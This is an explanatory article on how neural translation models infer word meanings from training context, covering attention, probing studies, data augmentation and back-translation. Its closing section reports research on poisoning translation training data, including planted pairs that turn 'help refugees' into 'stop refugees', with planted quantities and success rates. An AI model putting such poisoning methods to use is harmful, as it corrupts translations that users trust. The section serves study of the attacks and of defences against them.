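# How neural machine translation infers word meaning from training context, and where this makes it fragile

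## How a translation model learns what words mean

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that a computer tunes on example translations. Nobody gives the network a dictionary or a grammar, so anything it learns about word meanings comes from the examples. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) reports that Google Translate rendered "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as "John traf seine Frau in der heißen Quelle von 1988". A *Quelle* is a source of water, but the year makes it clear that the sentence is about the season, which is *Frühling* in German. Without "hot" in the sentence, Google Translate translated "spring" as the season. Emelin and colleagues suspected that "hot spring" and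 *Quelle* had appeared together too often in the training data.

### From sentence pairs to a translation

The training data is a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. One source is institutions that publish in several languages. The much-used Europarl corpus, for example, is made up of the proceedings of the European Parliament. Fadaee (2020) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, that good parallel text is expensive because professional translators have to write it. Companies therefore also collect translated pages from the public web, as Google did in 2020 according to Caswell and Liang (2020) in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*. A standard English–German research corpus of the 2010s held about 4.5 million sentence pairs.

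A network reads and writes symbols from a fixed list, and a list of all words would be far too long. Early systems kept the 30,000 to 50,000 most frequent words and treated the rest as unknown. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) instead split rare words into pieces. Their procedure, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in the corpus, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Frequent words end up whole, while rare ones stay in parts. After a few merges on the toy vocabulary "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", for example, it splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". The rationale is that a competent translator can often translate a new word from its parts, as when "solar system" becomes *Sonnensystem*.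 Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues inspected, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. The pieces need not make sense, though. Fadaee gives the example of "sceptical" split into "scep", "tic" and "al". Researchers call each symbol on the final list a token.

Every token has a vector, a row of numbers that the network starts its calculations from. In translation models, these vectors usually begin as random values and are adjusted during training. A word as common as "spring" is almost certainly a single token, so the season, the water source and the metal coil all start from the same vector. The network can distinguish these meanings only by using the rest of the sentence.

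That is the work of the encoder, the half of the network that turns the source (the text to be translated) into a sequence of vectors, one per token. The other half, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time, and at each step its input consists of the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. Most systems since the late 2010s build both halves on the Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Its central operation is attention. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, which measures how well the two match, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, $d_k$, to keep the products from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the results into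 positive weights that add up to one. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

After one such step the vector for "spring" differs from sentence to sentence. It now contains something of "hot", something of "1988" and something of the other words, in proportions that depend on the parameters. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, with eight attention calculations side by side in each, and added a signal for word order, which attention by itself ignores. In the encoder a token can draw on words to both sides of it. The decoder can draw on the whole source but only on the part of the translation that already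 exists. (Google Translate in mid-2020 was a hybrid. It joined a Transformer encoder to an older type of decoder, a recurrent network, which passes information along from one token to the next; Caswell and Liang's team had found it much faster and not significantly worse.)

Training consists of predicting, token by token, a translation that a human has already written. For each sentence pair the network receives the source $X$ and the opening tokens of the human translation, and computes a probability for every token in the target vocabulary as the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token the translator actually used. Over a parallel corpus $D$, with each translation $Y$ consisting of tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, the quantity to minimise is:

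$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(X,Y)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p\,(y_i\mid y_{<i},X)$$

Suppose the translator wrote *Frühling*. If the network gave that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.05, the loss is about 3. An optimisation procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of steps (100,000 for the smaller model of Vaswani and colleagues).

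The loss formula has no term for meaning. One network might translate "spring" as *Frühling* (the season) because the sentence mentions a year, and another because the word "hot" is absent. Both have the same loss as long as their predictions match on every training sentence.

After training, the network has no human translation to follow and must continue from its own output. Systems look for the translation with the highest total probability, but there are far too many possible translations to check, so they use a shortcut called beam search. They keep a handful of the best partial translations, extend each with every possible next token, keep the best handful of the results, and repeat until the leading candidates reach an end marker. Fadaee gives five to ten as the usual number of candidates. She also describes a weakness called exposure bias, which arises because the network is trained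 only to continue correct beginnings but in use may have to continue its own mistakes. For example, if all the remaining candidates contain *Quelle*, the network has to continue from that word even if it is wrong.

### The company words keep

The idea that word meanings can be learned from text alone is older than neural networks. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that the more two words differ in meaning, the more the surroundings in which they occur differ. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Skipgram, a widely used later method, applies this idea by training a small network to predict the words within a few places of a given word. Since similar words have similar neighbours, they end up with similar vectors.

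A parallel corpus contains evidence about word senses that text in one language lacks. Each time "spring" occurs, the translator has already decided which sense it has, and unintentionally labels it by writing *Frühling* (the season), *Quelle* (the water source) or *Feder* (the coil). A network trained only on such a corpus has no evidence of meaning beyond these pairings of contexts with translations, so it has no independent way to detect that the corpus is one-sided. For example, "hot spring" may well occur only in sentences about bathing. If a new sentence uses the phrase for a warm season, the network also has evidence for that sense from the many phrases like "the spring of 1945", and its translation depends on which of the two patterns has more weight in the trained parameters.

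People also learn most of their vocabulary from context, so learning this way is not a flaw in itself. Fadaee makes this point at the start of her thesis, then quotes the psychologist George Miller, who wrote in 1985 that fine distinctions of meaning require "a great deal more than the linguistic values of words". It is an open question how much of this additional knowledge a network can learn from text, and the answer may differ between a network trained on four million sentence pairs and one trained on much of the web.

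The word "context" has two meanings here. A word's training context is the set of words that surrounded it in the sentences of the training data, and its sentence context is the set of words around it in the sentence being translated. The network receives only the sentence context as input, but the training contexts have shaped its parameters, which determine how it interprets that input. An example that Fadaee takes from Rios and colleagues shows how narrow the effect of training can be. The German word *Anlagen* can mean investments or industrial plants. Given a sentence that contained it twice, both times about investments, a system wrote "hedge fund assets are not necessarily more risky than traditional plants". The surrounding words that led the system to the right meaning for the first occurrence did not do so for the second.

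### Translation by large language models

The systems described so far learn from parallel text. Many current translators are LLM translators, which are general large language models asked to translate. On 12 December 2025, Google Translate began using Google's Gemini models for text, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly twenty languages, including German (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). In September 2026, its Android app in Japan still offered the older kind of service as a "classic" setting alongside an "advanced" Gemini setting (Ishii, 2026, *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*).

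An LLM translator learns first from running text, most of it without any translation attached. It learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, which is the objective above without the source sentence. Most such models have no separate encoder, and the source is the first part of a text that the model continues. *In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) describes a typical sequence of further training for a model with strengthened Japanese: more pretraining on running text, then fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After that, the model can translate from a plain request. In the 2025 round of WMT, the yearly conference whose shared tests serve as the field's main comparison, the organisers gave every language model an instruction and no example translations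 (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

The search for the best output has also changed. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues, including Fadaee's supervisor Christof Monz, prompted a language model to write and refine a series of candidate translations. Language models then compared the candidates two at a time and voted.

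An LLM translator learns word meanings from more text and more varied text. Its training data includes dictionaries, travel guides and history books, so "spring" appears in far more kinds of context than it would in parliamentary debates and film subtitles. The evidence for a word's meaning is still the context it appears in, so Harris's idea applies as well as it did before.

Researchers long compared translation systems using BLEU, which counts the word sequences (up to four words long) that a translation shares with a human reference translation and lowers the score if the output is too short. COMET is a neural network trained to predict the ratings that human judges would give. Researchers now increasingly use language models as judges instead of either metric. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reports that on the WMT26 data, the best of these judges reached an average correlation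 with human ratings of about 0.83, against 0.74 for a 2022 version of COMET and 0.73 for a variant of BLEU. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, drops the older trained metrics for the same reason. BLEU is also poorly suited to studying word senses, because it penalizes a wrong sense no more than a harmless synonym that isn't in the reference.

LLM translators are well ahead on the newer measure, which uses language models as judges. Tencent's team used such judges to score translations of the WMT26 test set from 0 to 100. Microsoft's commercial translation service got 67, Tencent's own largest model 86 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 89. But when the team reviewed 5,000 real-world outputs of its previous model, from earlier in 2026, it found at least one accuracy problem in 56 per cent of them. The team names faithfulness, meaning how closely the output follows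 the source, as the main remaining source of error. The new model cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43 per cent, which is a large improvement but still leaves many mistranslations.

### Fadaee's question and three kinds of edit

The first half of Fadaee's thesis is about how context helps translation. She asks whether the topic of a whole document can separate the senses of a word such as "bat", and then whether words translate better when they appear in more varied sentences in the training data, first for rare words and later for any word the model predicts with low confidence. In her third research question, she asks how vulnerable neural translation models are "as a result of relying on the observed context in the training data" when they infer meaning. She studies this with idioms, whose meaning does not follow from their parts, and with ordinary sentences without rare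 words, in which she makes one small change and compares the translations. In the second set of tests, she found what she calls volatility, the inconsistent translation of nearly identical, well-formed sentences.

A translation can change unexpectedly for reasons that have little to do with training contexts, for instance because two candidates were almost tied in the beam search. Tests that look only at outputs can therefore show that a model is fragile, but not that reliance on familiar contexts is the cause. Showing the cause requires connecting the errors to what the training data contained, and experiments on this subject differ greatly in how far they do so.

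They share the method of editing a sentence slightly and seeing how this affects its translation. The result can be interpreted only if it is clear beforehand whether and how the translation should change.

If an edit to the source sentence preserves its meaning, the old translation is still correct, so the output should stay the same or at least keep its meaning. Typing errors are the usual example of such edits. In work from 2018 that Fadaee discusses, Belinkov and Bisk scrambled letters inside words, so that "noise" became "iones". Replacing a rare word with a common synonym is a milder edit of the same kind.

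A local edit changes one detail of a sentence, and only the matching part of the translation should change. Fadaee changes "30" to "31" in "this is where I landed 30 years ago", so the German translation should differ only in that number. Inserting "hot" into the sentence about John's wife is also a local edit. It should have added *heißen* to the translation without changing the season.

A meaning-altering edit makes the old translation wrong, so the test is whether the output changes at all. If "The drug is safe for children" becomes "The drug is not safe for children" and the German stays the same, the translation has failed, however well it reads. This failure is called undesirable invariance. Strictly speaking, changing a number also alters the meaning, but after a local edit like that the experimenter checks whether the rest of the sentence stays stable, rather than looking for any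 appropriate change. Fadaee left negation out of her own tests because it can rearrange a whole sentence, so nobody can say with confidence which parts of the translation should have stayed the same.

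## How the surrounding sentence selects a sense inside the model

The German noun *Stelle* can mean a job or a place. In a translation network, both senses start from the same vector, the word's embedding. When the sentence also contains *garantiert* ("guaranteed") and *Leuten* ("people"), self-attention within the encoder blends some of these neighbours into the vector for *Stelle*. To translate *Stelle* correctly as "job", the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors through separate attention calculations, known as cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder.

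The encoder might determine the word's sense before decoding begins, or the decoder might infer it from *garantiert* and *Leuten* as it generates the translation. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tried to find out which happens. They analysed small models, with at most eight encoder layers, trained on a few million sentence pairs.

These models made many mistakes with ambiguous words. Liu, Lu and Neubig (2017), in *Handling Homographs in Neural Machine Translation*, tested recurrent networks of about 85 million parameters. They compared the translation of each English word with a human reference and found that the models were less accurate on words with more senses in the Cambridge dictionary. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that the system produced. For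 a list of homographs (written forms with unrelated senses), F1 was 0.40 in translation into German, against 0.55 for all words. Into French it was 0.47 against 0.61, while Chinese showed no such gap. In a sentence about a couch that "takes up a lot of room", one French output translated "room" as *chambre*, a bedroom. Part of the gap may not reflect translation errors, since a word with many senses tends to have many acceptable translations and F1, like BLEU, accepts only those in the reference.

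Liu and colleagues attributed homograph errors to the use of a single vector per word. They added a small network that summarizes the whole sentence and attaches the summary to each word's embedding before encoding. This raised F1 in German by 0.025 for homographs and by 0.006 for all words. Most of the errors remained, but the larger gain for homographs suggests that the ordinary encoder had missed some useful context.

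### Where the decoder's attention goes

In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) expected the decoder to search the context when it translates an ambiguous noun. They trained a recurrent network and a Transformer to translate German into English and tested them on ContraWSD, Rios and colleagues' collection of about 7,200 examples covering 84 senses of German nouns. They scored the translations automatically and checked by hand the cases that this method could not classify. The recurrent network translated 80.2 per cent of the nouns correctly and the Transformer 85.5 per cent.

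Tang and colleagues measured how much cross-attention weight the decoder placed on each noun while writing that noun's translation. Ambiguous nouns received more weight than other words, the opposite of what would be expected if the decoder searched the context for clues. In the Transformer, the weight averaged 0.74 for ambiguous nouns, 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. In the recurrent network, the averages were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.48, so ambiguous nouns differed little from nouns in general. Translations were also correct more often when the weight on the noun was high. Tang and colleagues inferred that the encoder must already have put the necessary context into the noun's vector, although they had not examined the encoder's vectors.

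The averages combine layers that behaved differently. The weight on the noun rose until the fifth of the Transformer's eight decoder layers, then fell. In the sentence with *Stelle*, the fifth layer concentrated on the matching source words, while the eighth also put weight on *garantiert* and *Leuten* as the decoder produced "job". The decoder may therefore still collect some context in its later layers, after it has found the right word to translate.

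### What the encoder has already settled

A year later the same researchers tested their inference directly in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019). They trained a small classifier on vectors from inside finished translation models. Given one vector for an ambiguous German noun and one for a candidate translation, the classifier predicted whether the candidate fitted the sentence. They tested three kinds of vector for the noun. One was the noun's embedding, which is the same in every sentence, so a classifier using it can at best learn which sense is most common. The table gives the accuracies for the Transformer.

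| Vector for the noun | German–English | German–French |
|---|---:|---:|
| Embedding | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Highest encoder layer | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Highest decoder layer | 98.3% | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first encoder layer, and accuracy kept rising with each further layer. The decoder added little. Recurrent networks showed the same pattern with slightly lower accuracy.

The self-attention weights help to explain how context reaches the representation of an ambiguous noun. In the first layer of the German–English model, 87 per cent of ambiguous nouns had their highest weight on themselves. From the second layer on, much more of the weight was on other words. Ambiguous nouns had less weight on themselves than nouns in general did, and after the first layer their weight was spread over fewer words. This would be expected if the sense depends on a few informative neighbours.

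The 2018 result only appears to contradict this one, because the two findings concern different attention calculations. In the encoder, ambiguous nouns attend to neighbouring words more than other nouns do. By the time the decoder starts generating the translation, the noun's vector already contains most of the relevant context, so the decoder can attend mainly to that one position.

Marvin and Koehn (2018), in *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, had taken a more pessimistic view of the encoder. They trained four English–French models with one to four encoder layers and extracted the top-layer vectors for "right", "like", "last" and "case" from 426 hand-labelled sentences. If deeper encoders separate senses better, the vectors for each sense should sit closer together and farther from those of other senses as layers are added. Two standard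 clustering measures showed no such trend. A linear classifier trained to predict the sense averaged 76, 88, 85 and 74 per cent for the four models.

These numbers come from very little data. Marvin and Koehn had 75 usable sentences with "right" and tested the classifier on a fifth of them, so its best result (63 per cent) and its worst (44 per cent) differ by about three sentences. They called the study preliminary. They also compared separate models of different depths, whereas Tang and colleagues compared the layers of one model and trained their classifier on about 40,000 examples. The later study is much stronger evidence on whether deeper layers carry more information about senses.

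In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) measured how many words of an English–German translation they could recover from each layer. They trained a linear map from the layer's vectors to the model's own output step, which they left unchanged. They recovered 41 per cent of the words from the embeddings alone, 49 per cent from the sixth encoder layer and 71 per cent from the last decoder layer. The decoder thus contributes much more to word choice in general than to the sense of ambiguous nouns. This is plausible because it must also determine word order, inflection and which of several synonyms suits the words already written.

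### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Researchers call a classifier of this kind a probe. A successful probe shows that a vector contains information about the sense, but not that the rest of the network uses this information, because the network runs without the probe. In Tang and colleagues' two studies, the probe judged 97 per cent of candidates correctly from encoder vectors, while a similar Transformer translated only about 85 per cent of the nouns correctly. The probe's task is easier, since it only has to accept or reject a candidate, while the decoder must find the word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. But the decoder may also sometimes fail to use the information the encoder provides.

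A probe's accuracy can also partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. Each sentence in the 2019 experiment yielded about seven pairs of noun and candidate, and Tang and colleagues chose the test pairs at random. Nearly every test sentence must therefore also have appeared in the probe's training data with other candidates, which probably raised the accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked for a similar problem by repeating their measurement on an encoder with random parameters. They still recovered 24 per cent of the words, presumably because different words still have different vectors, from which the linear map can learn a crude dictionary. But accuracy was no higher at the last layer than at the embeddings in the random encoder, while it rose by more than eight points between them in the trained one.

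To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the network and see how its output changes. Wang, Peng and Liu (2023) partly did this in *Learning Homographic Disambiguation Representation for Neural Machine Translation*. They first trained an encoder to separate the senses of homographs, then built it into a translation model. BLEU rose by up to 2.3 points, and translation of ambiguous words improved in a separate test. This supports the view that the encoder's vectors matter, though the extra training may also have helped in other ways. Researchers can intervene more precisely by switching off a single component (ablation) or copying a vector from one sentence's calculation into another's (activation patching), but they have mostly applied these methods to large language models.

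### Sense selection in large language models

Most language models have no separate encoder, and each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. In "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", the vector for "spring" can therefore include information from "hot" but not from "1988". An LLM translator can still use the year, because the whole source comes before the translation, but it has to combine the year with "spring" at a later token. The account in which a noun's vector already holds the whole context when translation begins therefore has to be modified for these models.

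Models that read in both directions separate senses better. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models on 100 homonyms per language. For each layer, they measured how many degrees closer a word's vectors were when its sense was the same than when it differed, after correcting for the similarity of random words. For English, a bidirectional model with 434 million parameters reached 25 degrees, while the best Llama model, with 8 billion, reached 17. The best layer varied by model. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models separated English senses most clearly in their lower or middle layers, but the two largest GPT-2 models did so in their last layer.

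Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that help select a word's sense. Heads are attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. The study tested the Pythia family of language models on phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the clue comes before the noun. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head put an average weight of 0.76 on the clue, but it mainly attended to whatever word came just before. In "friendly sort of lamb", it put most of its weight on "of". Another head in the same layer still attended to the clue. Switching off these heads, singly or together, lowered the model's score by about 21 percentage points more than switching off other heads in the layer. The score measured how well distances between vectors predicted human judgements of whether two uses had related meanings. A model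 with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the clue in different positions, whether it was a noun or a verb. Switching them off lowered the score by less than one point on average and had no detectable effect in the best layer, probably because other heads do the same thing. Larger models may therefore not depend on any single head to choose a sense.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied models of up to 32 billion parameters. The vectors of an ambiguous word in two contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the predictions for the next word continued to diverge. When the researchers swapped vectors between pairs of sentences in the early layers, the prediction mostly stayed the same, and 23 to 34 per cent of the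 ten most likely next words matched those of the other sentence. The match was 66 to 79 per cent for swaps in the middle layers and at least 95 per cent for swaps in the late layers.

The late-layer result is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model computes its next word from the last layer's vector, so replacing that vector replaces the prediction, however the two sentences differ. The middle-layer result is more informative, but a swapped vector carries over everything the model has gathered from the other sentence, not only the word's sense. Some of the test sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word, where it can't affect that word's vector in a left-to-right model. Such a model computes exactly the same vector for "pen" in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs".

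Probes give a different picture of the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, a linear probe for the 1,000 most frequent senses in a labelled corpus did worse at intermediate depths than in the early layers, and only partly recovered later. The two results can both be right, because Scott and colleagues measured distances between uses of the same word, whereas this probe had to pick from the senses of many words. Information about which word is present helps with that task, and early layers probably preserve it best.

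Unlike the experiments above, *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) had language models translate, in 20 translation directions. Lasnier and colleagues gave the models example translations, then spoiled the examples by using the wrong target languages or by substituting unrelated sentences in the right language. Next they restored the normal output of one attention head at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. Fewer than 1 per cent of the heads made a marked difference, and those that mattered for the target language were largely separate from those that mattered for preserving meaning. Adding the typical output of about 1 per cent of the heads from each group made a 12-billion-parameter model translate about as well without an instruction as with one. These heads appear to make the model produce an equivalent sentence in a particular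 language. Lasnier and colleagues did not test ambiguous words, so their experiment does not show where an LLM translator selects *Frühling* or *Quelle*.

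## What changes when new contexts are added to the training data

A classifier can detect a word's sense in an encoder's vectors, but it can't identify which training sentences put it there. A more direct test is to change the training data, train a new model and compare its translations with those of the old one. Fadaee and her co-authors added sentences to improve the translation of difficult words, and security researchers added sentences to make systems mistranslate chosen words. Both had large effects, but it is harder to tell whether these came from the new contexts or just from the words appearing more often.

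### New sentences for rare words

A word that occurs only a few dozen times in a parallel corpus appears in few contexts, so the network has little evidence for how to translate it. Fadaee, Bisazza and Monz (2017), in *Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, created more contexts for such words by editing existing sentence pairs. The idea comes from image recognition, where flipping or cropping a photograph gives a new training example with the same label. Changing a word usually changes the sentence's meaning, so Fadaee et al. edited both sentences in a pair and required only that they remain translations of each other.

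They first listed every word in the 30,000-word vocabulary that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data. To find places where these words would fit, they used two language models, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. A rare word could replace the original word at a position if both models ranked it among the 1,000 most probable words there. For example, "motorbike" can replace "car" in "My sister drives a car", but it can't replace "plant" in "Alice waters the plant".

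They then had to replace the matching word in the translation. A program had aligned the words of each sentence pair and estimated how often one word translates another. For a rare word $s'$ at a position matching position $j$ in the translation, they chose the candidate $t'$ with the highest product of three probabilities:

$$t'=\arg\max_{t}\;P(s'\mid t)\;P(t\mid s')\;P_{LM}(t\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

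The researchers used three scores to choose a translation for each substituted word. Two measure how reliably the word and a candidate translate each other in the corpus. The third comes from a language model and measures how well the candidate follows the preceding words of the translation. If no candidate was good enough, the researchers discarded the pair. In one successful case, "voluntarily" replaced "not" in "I had been told that you would not be speaking today", and *freiwillig* replaced *nicht* in the German. They stopped at 500 new pairs per rare word.

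To simulate a language pair with little data, Fadaee and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a random tenth of an English–German corpus, about 371,000 sentence pairs. Adding the edited pairs brought the total to 6 million. The table gives BLEU scores on the 2015 WMT test set.

| Training data | German–English | English–German |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small corpus | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| Small corpus and repeated pairs | 12.9 | 10.7 |
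| Small corpus and edited pairs | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Full corpus (3.9 million real pairs) | 22.0 | 18.5 |

The edited pairs raised BLEU by 2.0 to 2.9 points across three test sets and both translation directions. This is a clear gain, but it closed only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap to the full corpus.

The effect on rare words was larger. When translating into English, the new system produced three times as many of the reference translations' rare words as the old one. One test sentence gives a tunnel's dimensions, including a width of 90 *Zentimeter*. The old system wrote "the wine consists of about 1,20 m and 90 of the canal", while the new one correctly wrote "90 centimetres wide". But the count of rare words covers the vocabulary of the whole test set, so it does not show whether each word appeared in the right sentence.

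The new system also produced longer translations, with German–English output averaging 92 per cent of the length of the references, up from 88 per cent. BLEU penalises short output, so this change alone would raise the score by about 5 per cent, roughly a quarter of the gain. Fadaee and colleagues attribute the extra length to the new system translating rare words that the old one left out. If so, the extra length is part of the same improvement.

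### Repetition as an alternative explanation

The middle row of the table shows a control experiment in which Fadaee and colleagues added the pairs they had selected for editing to the corpus unedited, again reaching 6 million pairs. BLEU rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the edited pairs. Training the original system for longer did not have the same effect. Much of the improvement therefore came from repeating part of the corpus, though it isn't clear why this helps so much.

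The edits account for the remaining 0.4 to 1.3 points. Inserting "centimetres" into hundreds of sentences gives the word new contexts but also makes it far more frequent. The control does not separate these effects, because the repeated pairs lack the inserted words. A better control would repeat the original sentences that contain "centimetres" until the word is as frequent as in the edited corpus. If the edited corpus still gave better translations, the improvement would have to come from the new contexts. The tripled number of rare words could also come from either effect, since the comparison was with the original small corpus.

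Some of the new contexts were nonsense, such as a training sentence with a speed limit of "five centimetres per hour". This sentence contains no true information about centimetres, but it pairs the word with *Zentimeter* and places it after a number. The network may have needed little more than that to translate the sentence about the tunnel. Translating a homograph such as "spring" takes more, because a word can be frequent overall and still rare in one of its senses.

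### Back-translation of difficult words

Back-translation provides new contexts written by people. To improve a German–English system, researchers take English text that has no translation, translate it into German with a second system, and add the pairs to the training data. The German half contains machine errors, but people wrote the English half, which the system learns to produce. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch showed in 2016 that adding randomly chosen English sentences in this way improves neural translation.

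Fadaee and Monz (2018), in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, asked which sentences are most useful to back-translate. They first added randomly selected sentences to 4.5 million real pairs. With as many synthetic pairs as real ones, German–English BLEU rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the test set. Four times as many synthetic pairs as real ones helped only slightly more, and ten times as many made the system worse than having none.

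Moderate amounts of synthetic German did little harm, despite the errors in it. Fadaee and Monz trained a system on half of the parallel corpus plus a back-translated version of the other half. Its BLEU score was 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than with the human-written German. But the system that produces the back-translations has to be reasonably good. In the 2017 experiment, where that system was trained on the small corpus, back-translation added at most 1.5 points, and tripling the amount of synthetic data removed most of that gain.

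Fadaee and Monz then measured which words had benefited by averaging the training loss for each token in the target vocabulary over all its occurrences. After random back-translation, this mean loss rose slightly for most tokens and fell most for those that had started with a high loss, most of which were infrequent. They next chose sentences containing high-loss tokens, defined as those with a mean loss above 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 1 per cent for the correct token. A simpler variant chose sentences containing tokens that occurred fewer than 5,000 times. All versions added as many synthetic pairs as there were real ones. The table gives BLEU scores on the 2016 test set.

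| Sentences selected for back-translation | German–English | English–German |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5 | 28.0 |
| Random | 36.3 | 30.7 |
| Containing infrequent tokens | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Containing tokens with high loss | 37.8 | 31.5 |

Selection by loss scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than random selection on every test set, and between 0.2 points lower and 0.7 points higher than selection by frequency. Knowing that a word is uncommon was thus almost as useful as knowing that the model predicts it badly. Fadaee calls the frequency method "hard to outperform" in her thesis.

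In a further experiment, Fadaee and Monz selected sentences by context. The model predicted "Rock" badly in a sentence about the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so they looked for sentences in which "Rock" had similar neighbouring words. They accepted other sentences about the Hall of Fame and rejected those about John D. Rockefeller or the Hard Rock Café. They judged similarity either by matching the neighbouring words exactly or by comparing their average vectors, which lets different words with related meanings match.

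This comparison comes closest to separating the effect of context from that of frequency, because the difficult words and the amount of added data stayed the same while the contexts varied. Scores were higher with the more varied contexts, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 BLEU. Chance differences between training runs can easily be that large, and these scores, unlike those for random selection, were not averages over three runs. BLEU is also an insensitive measure here, because the difficult words make up a small part of any test set. The result therefore doesn't show whether more varied contexts help.

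The problematic contexts were also hard to characterize. Fadaee examined several training sentences in which "dangerously" translated *gefährlich*. The loss on the word piece "danger" varied widely across these sentences, and she found nothing in the surrounding words to explain the variation.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful examples in training data. It is a practical concern because developers collect much of their data from the public web. It also helps researchers study how models learn, because they can train two systems that differ only in the planted examples and test both on the targeted words.

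In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) planted sentence pairs that translated the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" and the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". In a corpus of about 197,000 pairs with no correct examples of the targeted expression, 16 planted pairs, or 0.008 per cent of the data, produced the wrong translation in more than 60 per cent of test sentences.

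They also poisoned a copy of the system that had won the German–English track at WMT in 2019, trained on 29.6 million pairs, including 6,356 correct examples of "immigrants". The attack worked in 1 per cent of test sentences with 512 planted pairs, 53 per cent with 2,048 (about 0.007 per cent of the data) and 87 per cent with 4,096. BLEU on ordinary text stayed within 0.3 points of the clean system's score, so a general quality test would not have revealed the problem.

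Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, poisoned the text used for back-translation, which outsiders can influence more easily because it needs no translations. They used two methods to attach an unwanted description to a name or noun, such as "dopey" to Albert Einstein. With the more elaborate method, 1,024 planted sentences made the description appear in 40 to 93 per cent of test sentences in a small system. That method still worked with the same number of planted sentences in a system with 5 million parallel pairs, where they put the planted share at 0.02 per cent of the training data. The simpler method worked there in only 0.7 per cent of cases.

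The attention weights suggest that the network could memorize the planted phrase and continue it from its own output, as well as translate it from the source. When there were many planted sentences relative to the size of the corpus, the decoder put little weight on the source words for "Albert Einstein" after it had begun the phrase, and most of the weight was on punctuation or the end marker. With fewer planted sentences, the weight stayed on the name.

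In systems that translate between many languages, new contexts in one language pair can affect translation in another. For *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer on nearly 99 million sentence pairs in English and five Asian languages. They planted 1,024 pairs in the Malay–Javanese data to make the system produce an unwanted word. The word appeared in 13 to 20 per cent of test translations from Indonesian into English, although the Indonesian–English data was clean. Malay and Indonesian share many words. When they planted Tamil words instead, the effect spread to other translations from Tamil, which has its own script, but not to translation from English into Indonesian. The network had linked the unwanted output to a written form, and words with the same meaning in another script were unaffected.

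The researchers tested several defences:

- **Further training on clean data** worked best. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attack succeeded in at most 3 per cent of cases, on average, after the poisoned system had trained on a second, clean corpus. The order matters, however. Correct examples in the first round of training gave little protection when the second round was poisoned.
- **Adding verified correct examples** of a vulnerable phrase raised the number of planted pairs that an attacker needed.
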